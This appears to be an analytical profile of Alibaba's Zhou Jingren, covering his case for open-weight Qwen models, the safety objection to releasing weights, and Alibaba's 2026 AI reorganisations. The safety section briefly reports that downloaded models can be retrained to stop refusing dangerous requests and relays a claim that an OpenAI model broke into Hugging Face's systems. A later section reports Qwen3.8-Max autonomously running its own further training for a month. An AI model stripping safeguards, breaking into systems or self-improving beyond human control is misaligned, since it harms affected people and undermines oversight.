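In his 2024 conference speech, Zhou argued mainly that training a large model is too expensive for most developers and smaller companies, so they need to use someone else's. He spoke of "lowering the barriers of generative AI adoption" for businesses of all sizes. As evidence of demand, he said that the number of customers of Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's platform for building AI applications, had grown from 90,000 to 230,000 in two months. But Longport's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024) notes that Alibaba had cut its prices in May, by 97% for one flagship model. Zhou himself linked the new customers to the cuts, so the growth is weak evidence of the effect of open weights.

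In a fuller argument to LatePost, he said that models would become a basic input for business, as data and computing power already were, and that releasing them would spread their use. Companies could try a free model without much hesitation, outside developers would improve it, and Alibaba would learn from their work. LatePost quoted Harry Shum, a former Microsoft colleague of Zhou's, as saying that the company in first place keeps its technology closed and the one in second place opens it. Zhou pointed to successful open software such as Spark, which processes large data sets, and the phone system Android. He concluded that "not open-sourcing actually carries greater risk", because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often moves ahead.

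The examples are reasonable, but the comparison is loose. Many programmers can improve Spark by editing its code, but someone who adapts Qwen gets a separate model, and Alibaba has to decide whether to use anything from it in the next version. Only a few companies can afford to train that next version.

Zhou also emphasized choice. He said that Alibaba picked the sizes of Qwen3 to suit different users: four billion parameters for phones, eight billion for personal computers and cars, and 32 billion for companies. Developers were free to try competing models, and Alibaba Cloud offered DeepSeek's as well as its own. Wang Qian, a robotics founder on the television programme, said that his company needed open weights because it was building its own model for robots and had to combine it closely with an existing model for language and vision, which was impossible with a closed one. Most of the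 panel were Alibaba customers, so their praise for Qwen is weak evidence, but Wang's technical reason is a good one.

On the same programme, Zhou said that so few companies could afford the necessary computing power that the most advanced AI might end up with a handful of technology giants. He argued that a technology this important "shouldn't be owned by only a few players".

In February 2026 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that the company made money from open models because customers trained and ran them on its cloud. Li Wenyao similarly reported from Apsara that many companies ran Alibaba's open models themselves, but on Alibaba Cloud. Zhou told LatePost that models and cloud services had equal priority because each depended on the other. Alibaba can therefore give away a model and still sell the computing power to run it, which a company that only makes models can't do.

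The commercial motive doesn't make his arguments wrong, since free models do save smaller companies a cost they couldn't bear. The closed Max models are a bigger problem for his argument that the most advanced AI should not belong to a few companies. If that is right, it's hard to see why Alibaba should keep its own most advanced model. Alibaba's conduct more closely fits a policy of releasing whatever brings in cloud customers and holding back what sells better as a service. Its claims for openness also go further than its releases. Alizila says that open source lets researchers inspect training data, but its own description of the Qwen-7B release mentions only code, weights and documentation.

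### The pace of development

Zhou usually describes progress in AI as gradual. He told LatePost that o1, the OpenAI model that made long reasoning popular, was a new capability but not a new paradigm, a term he reserved for the general method of training base models on large amounts of data. He accepted that the supply of text had a visible limit, but thought models could still improve because developers had hardly used video and other visual data.

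At Apsara he said much the same about competition, telling reporters that "innovation isn't about holding back for a big reveal" and that what mattered was how fast a company could improve its models, cloud and hardware together. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had just set out a path to artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans, with systems that improve themselves as the last stage. Zhou said the main difficulty of the next stage was getting AI to learn and evolve without human help. He named three challenges, which were managing memory, combining different media and controlling energy use, but did not include keeping such a system under human control.

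### Safety and the objection to open weights

Zhou has left almost no public record on AI safety, misuse or regulation. The "greater risk" he described to LatePost was being overtaken technically and commercially. When he mentioned security there, he meant it as part of a reliable cloud service. He is not known to have answered the main objection to releasing weights, which is that a developer can't take them back.

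A company that runs a model on its own servers can block an abusive customer, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. It loses that control over downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Qwen's success makes this harder to deal with, because correcting the original does not change the roughly 200,000 derivative models already in circulation. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, argued that the popularity of Chinese open models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) raised the same concern.

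In July 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News replied in a commentary that many independent users find and repair faults faster than one company can. It described how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In its account, Hugging Face's security team ran into obstacles when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, then finished within hours using GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines. CCTV News also proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, open basic capabilities freely and restrict access to high-risk ones.

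The incident is good evidence that open models can help defenders. It doesn't resolve the problem of recall, since people who want to misuse a model have no reason to install a repaired version. The proposal for graded release addresses the objection more directly, because it deals with the danger before anyone can download the weights. The closest Zhou has come to a reply of his own is his worry about a few giants controlling AI, which concerns who holds power over the technology rather than how people might misuse it.

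Alibaba has said and done more about AI safety than Zhou has, though the company's measures and positions don't show what he himself thinks. The Qwen3 team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data for several qualities, including safety, to help it choose what to use. The company has also released Qwen3Guard, models that flag unsafe requests and answers, although anyone running their own copy of Qwen can leave it out. Daniel Zhang, Wu's predecessor as chief executive, said that accelerating and "hitting the brakes for security" were equally important, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba’s AI development could be stop-and-go*. In a draft paper on AI governance, Tsinghua University and Alibaba Group acknowledged that AI brings ethical and security problems.

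### The Alibaba Partnership

Caixin reported in January 2026 that Zhou had joined the Alibaba Partnership in October 2025. The Partnership is a small group of senior managers with special rights in steering the company, and it had shrunk from 28 members in 2023 to 26 in 2024 and 17 by June 2025. Caixin took his appointment as a sign of how much Alibaba expected AI to contribute to its growth.

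## From technology chief to chief scientist, March to December 2026

At the start of March 2026, Zhou was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab, with the Qwen team under him. By mid-June, Alibaba had reorganised its AI business three times, Zhou held neither job, and the group's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was directly in charge of the models.

### Lin Junyang's departure

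The Qwen team released the small open models of the Qwen3.5 series on 2 March. Lin Junyang, who led the team under Zhou, resigned the next day and announced it on X in the early hours of 4 March. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training, left at the same time. In post-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason after its main training. Hui Binyuan, the head of the coding models, had already gone to Meta in January. TMTPost wrote that the team lost nearly half its strength overnight, but that was probably an exaggeration, since news reports name only a handful of people.

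Nobody has confirmed why Lin left. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026), drawing on several Chinese media reports, pointed mainly to a reorganisation. Lin had run Qwen rather like a start-up, with one team handling every stage of a model's development. Alibaba was dividing that work among separate teams for pre-training (the first, largest stage of learning), post-training, text and multimodal models, which would have left Lin with less to manage. He had also taken Qwen into image generation, voice and robotics, where its work overlapped with that of other teams in the lab.

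Caixin Global similarly reported that Lin wanted to keep pre-training and post-training together, while the industry was moving towards separating them, and that he wanted the Qwen team to have more independent computing infrastructure.

An insider gave the Chinese business outlet Yicai another explanation. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) reports that Alibaba had assigned several teams to the same important project, a practice that Chinese internet companies call "racehorse". Lin's competitor was Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University who had moved to Tongyi Lab in September 2025. Both men reported to Zhou Jingren.

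Both versions mention Zhou Hao, who was a researcher at Google DeepMind until Zhou Jingren recruited him. He took over post-training from Yu and reported directly to Zhou Jingren instead of to Lin. Recode China AI thought this had caused tension with Lin, and Yicai's insider saw Zhou Hao as the next person to join the internal competition.

These explanations are compatible, though all depend on unnamed sources. They suggest that Zhou Jingren bears some responsibility for Lin's departure, since he hired Zhou Hao and had the competing team leaders report to him. It is less clear who decided to break up the Qwen team.

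Money and computing power may have mattered too. Alibaba Cloud had 27% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, against 49.2% for ByteDance's Volcano Engine, according to figures from the research firm IDC, cited by Lu. Qwen was not among the five most-used models on OpenRouter in one week of February, despite its huge number of downloads. Recode China AI suggested that Alibaba now wanted Qwen to bring in business, and that its consumer app was taking processors away from research. That is a reasonable guess about the pressure on the team, but there is little evidence that it made Lin resign.

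At a meeting of the whole lab on 4 March, Wu apologised for poor communication about the limits on computing power and said Qwen had always been his first priority. Zhou admitted that resources had been tight and suggested that he, too, had been marginalised inside the company. The only public source for his remark is Recode China AI's account of the meeting. If that account is accurate, Zhou felt he lacked influence before any of his job titles changed.

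At the meeting, the company said it was expanding the Qwen team. Its head of human resources ruled out making exceptions to get Lin back. The next day Wu told staff by email that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy and try harder to recruit leading researchers. Lin later founded a start-up, Pragmatik Labs.

Zhou took direct charge of Qwen's core technical team while keeping his existing posts. TMTPost described this as an emergency measure to keep development steady. In a more critical TMTPost commentary, *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗* ("Zhou Jingren hasn't left, but Alibaba's AI leadership is slowly wearing down"), AI唱反调 (2026) says that Wu also set up a three-person group to take over foundation models, dividing Zhou's authority over them for the first time. Both accounts can be true if Zhou ran the team day to day and the group made the larger decisions.

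### Token Hub and the technology committee

On 16 March Alibaba put its main AI units into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, under Wu. AI companies commonly charge by the token, so the name suggests a focus on selling AI output. The Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily lists five units: Tongyi Lab, the model-as-a-service business, and the Qwen, Wukong and AI Innovation business units. Zhou still ran Tongyi Lab and remained technology chief of the cloud business, but the lab was now part of Wu's group.

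The change on 8 April affected Zhou's own posts. In a letter to staff, Wu announced a technology committee for the whole group, with himself as its head and Zhou, Wu Zeming and Li Feifei as the other members. Zhou became its chief AI architect. Alibaba also turned Tongyi Lab into the Tongyi large-model business unit and kept Zhou in charge of it. He gave up the post of chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud to Li, a specialist in databases and distributed systems who joined Alibaba in 2018. (Li is not the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, whose name has the same Chinese characters.)

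Zhou therefore lost responsibility for the cloud's technology but kept responsibility for the models, and he gained influence over AI across the group. The extent of that influence is uncertain because other senior members of the committee had their own areas. Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer, was responsible for its business technology platform and the platform that runs AI models, according to National Business Daily (2026).

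Commentators disagreed about whether this was a promotion. TMTPost thought it was, since Zhou moved from one division's technology to the entire company's AI work. AI唱反调 thought he had lost half his responsibilities, and took the choice of a database specialist for the cloud job as a sign that Alibaba now valued infrastructure more than models. That inference is weak, because Alibaba raised the status of the model lab in the same letter. Zhou was also a database specialist, which is an ordinary background for someone running a cloud company's technology.

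### Chief scientist

Zhou headed the Tongyi unit for exactly two months. On 8 June Alibaba merged it with the Future Life Lab to form Token Foundry, and Wu took direct charge. DoNews (2026) reported that Zheng Bo would bring in the teams behind the AI projects Happy Horse and Happy Oyster. Zhou became chief scientist of Alibaba Group, with the task of founding an AI Future Research Institute to explore frontier AI.

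On 14 June Alibaba denied a rumour that Zhou had resigned. It told Southern Metropolis Daily and Southern Finance (2026) that the story was entirely false and that people were organising to spread it online. Zhou appeared in public as chief scientist three months later, which supports the denial.

According to National Business Daily, Alibaba said that chief scientist is the highest academic title in its technical system, and that the June appointment both recognised Zhou's contribution and looked to the future. Southern Metropolis Daily printed nearly the same words but attributed them to people familiar with the matter. The wording is so close that both newspapers probably got it from Alibaba. The company's annual report, published on 18 June, lists Zhou as a partner and senior vice president, so he kept a senior position in the group.

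Several commentators thought Zhou now had a higher title but less power, and TMTPost reported that many people in the industry agreed. Their best evidence is Alibaba's own announcement, which put the model developers under Wu and gave Zhou an institute that he still had to set up. AI唱反调 wrote that Zhou had lost all authority over staff, budgets and products. It cited no document or named source for this, and he presumably has some staff and money for the institute.

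AI唱反调 also argued that the post was awkward because the institute has little independence if Zhou reports to Wu, but if he doesn't, he has no clear place in a company where Wu runs all the core AI work directly. This is a fair point about the structure, although a research institute can be useful without being independent. The institute's influence will depend more on whether Token Foundry uses its results and gives it enough computing power.

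Alibaba may well have meant the title as an honour, even though Zhou lost day-to-day control of Qwen. It is unclear why Wu wanted the change. TrueView's commentary *周靖人走下主舞台* ("Zhou Jingren steps off the main stage", 2026) leans towards seeing a loss of power, but it also suggests an explanation that doesn't require a quarrel. Wu would handle strategy and resources, Zhou long-term research, and a younger manager the daily development of models, so that the project no longer depended on one person. Alibaba had good reason to want that after the disruption that followed Lin's exit. But the explanation is TrueView's guess, and neither Wu nor Zhou is known to have discussed the reasons publicly.

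### The autumn changes

Alibaba reorganised again in August. According to TrueView, the only known source for the details, the company combined its cloud business with T-Head, its chip design unit, in one division. It put the AI model lab, Qwen's consumer business and its office products in a second. Both divisions reported to Wu. TrueView does not give the institute's place in this structure.

Zhou's latest known public appearance was on 10 September at the Bund conference in Shanghai, a four-day technology event. DoNews' *2026外滩大会，我们该读懂哪些信号？* (2026) ("What signals should we read in the 2026 Bund conference?") gives the conference's theme as building a new AI economy. Zhou, appearing as chief scientist, joined Han Xinyi, chief executive of Ant, on a panel about AI agents. They discussed agent systems and the problem of giving an AI enough context to understand an individual.

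Later that month, Alibaba appointed Liu Dayiheng to lead Qwen's language model team. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* attributed the news to two employees, who said the appointment made the team's leadership clearer after the year's reorganisations. TrueView dates the formal appointment to the day before the Apsara Conference. It probably confirmed an existing arrangement, since AI唱反调 had written in June that Liu was running pre-training, post-training and the coding team inside Token Foundry.

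Zhou had presented the main AI releases at the previous three Apsara conferences. At the September 2026 conference he was not on the main forum's programme, and TrueView could not find his name in the guest list on the official website. Four speakers covered what he had presented alone the year before. One of them, Liu, spoke about turning Qwen into agents for real-world tasks.

TrueView took the new line-up as a sign that Alibaba cared less about having the best model and more about how many tokens it could sell. TrueView compared the change with Microsoft's new unit of 6,000 people to help customers use AI, and a similar $1 billion effort at Amazon's cloud business. If the whole industry is moving this way, the reorganisation may have had less to do with Zhou than the commentaries imply.

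His absence from the main forum is easy to explain, because he no longer ran the products Alibaba was launching. It is more surprising that the company didn't list its chief scientist among the guests at all, but a guest list is weak evidence of his standing, especially as he had spoken at another large conference twelve days earlier. No later change of post is publicly known. The institute is not known to have published any research, but it was founded only that summer.

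### Qwen after the handover

At the conference, Alibaba said its next main model, Qwen 4, was in training. It also announced plans for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, which it expects to have between five and ten trillion parameters. These models are meant to be products, unlike M6-10T, the ten-trillion-parameter experiment of 2021.

Alibaba also announced that its Qwen3.8-Max model had worked for a month without human help on its own further training (LiveNews.co.nz, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, 2026). The model designed the training process, checked the data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors, then began again. After 33 rounds, its score from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, had risen from 40 to 45.

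In another experiment, the model spent more than 60 hours improving the design of a chip component that carries data between other parts. It used chip-design software over 10,000 times and reduced the component's area by 42% without reducing its performance.

These results bear directly on Zhou's prediction a year earlier that learning without human help would be the main difficulty of AI's next stage. The training result is an impressive demonstration that the full cycle can run automatically. It is harder to judge how much the automation gained, because a month of work by engineers might also have raised the score.

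Alibaba continued to release the weights of some models and keep others closed. AI唱反调 reported that Qwen3.5-Omni was closed, although Alibaba had released other Qwen3.5 models openly. It is unclear whether the company has released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would break with its practice for the Max line, or whether it will release those of Qwen 4.

AI唱反调 expected the policy to become more restrictive. As Alibaba earns more from charging for each use of a model, every customer who can run a free copy elsewhere is a possible lost sale. Recode China AI had also predicted in March that Alibaba would invest less in open models, although it thought competition from DeepSeek would discourage the company from closing them altogether. But a source close to Alibaba Cloud told Yicai that the company still saw open models as a way to help it sell computing power. Wu's 5 March promise to continue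 the open-source strategy fits that view, but it doesn't specify which models the company will release. Zhou no longer makes that decision, because Token Foundry is under Wu.
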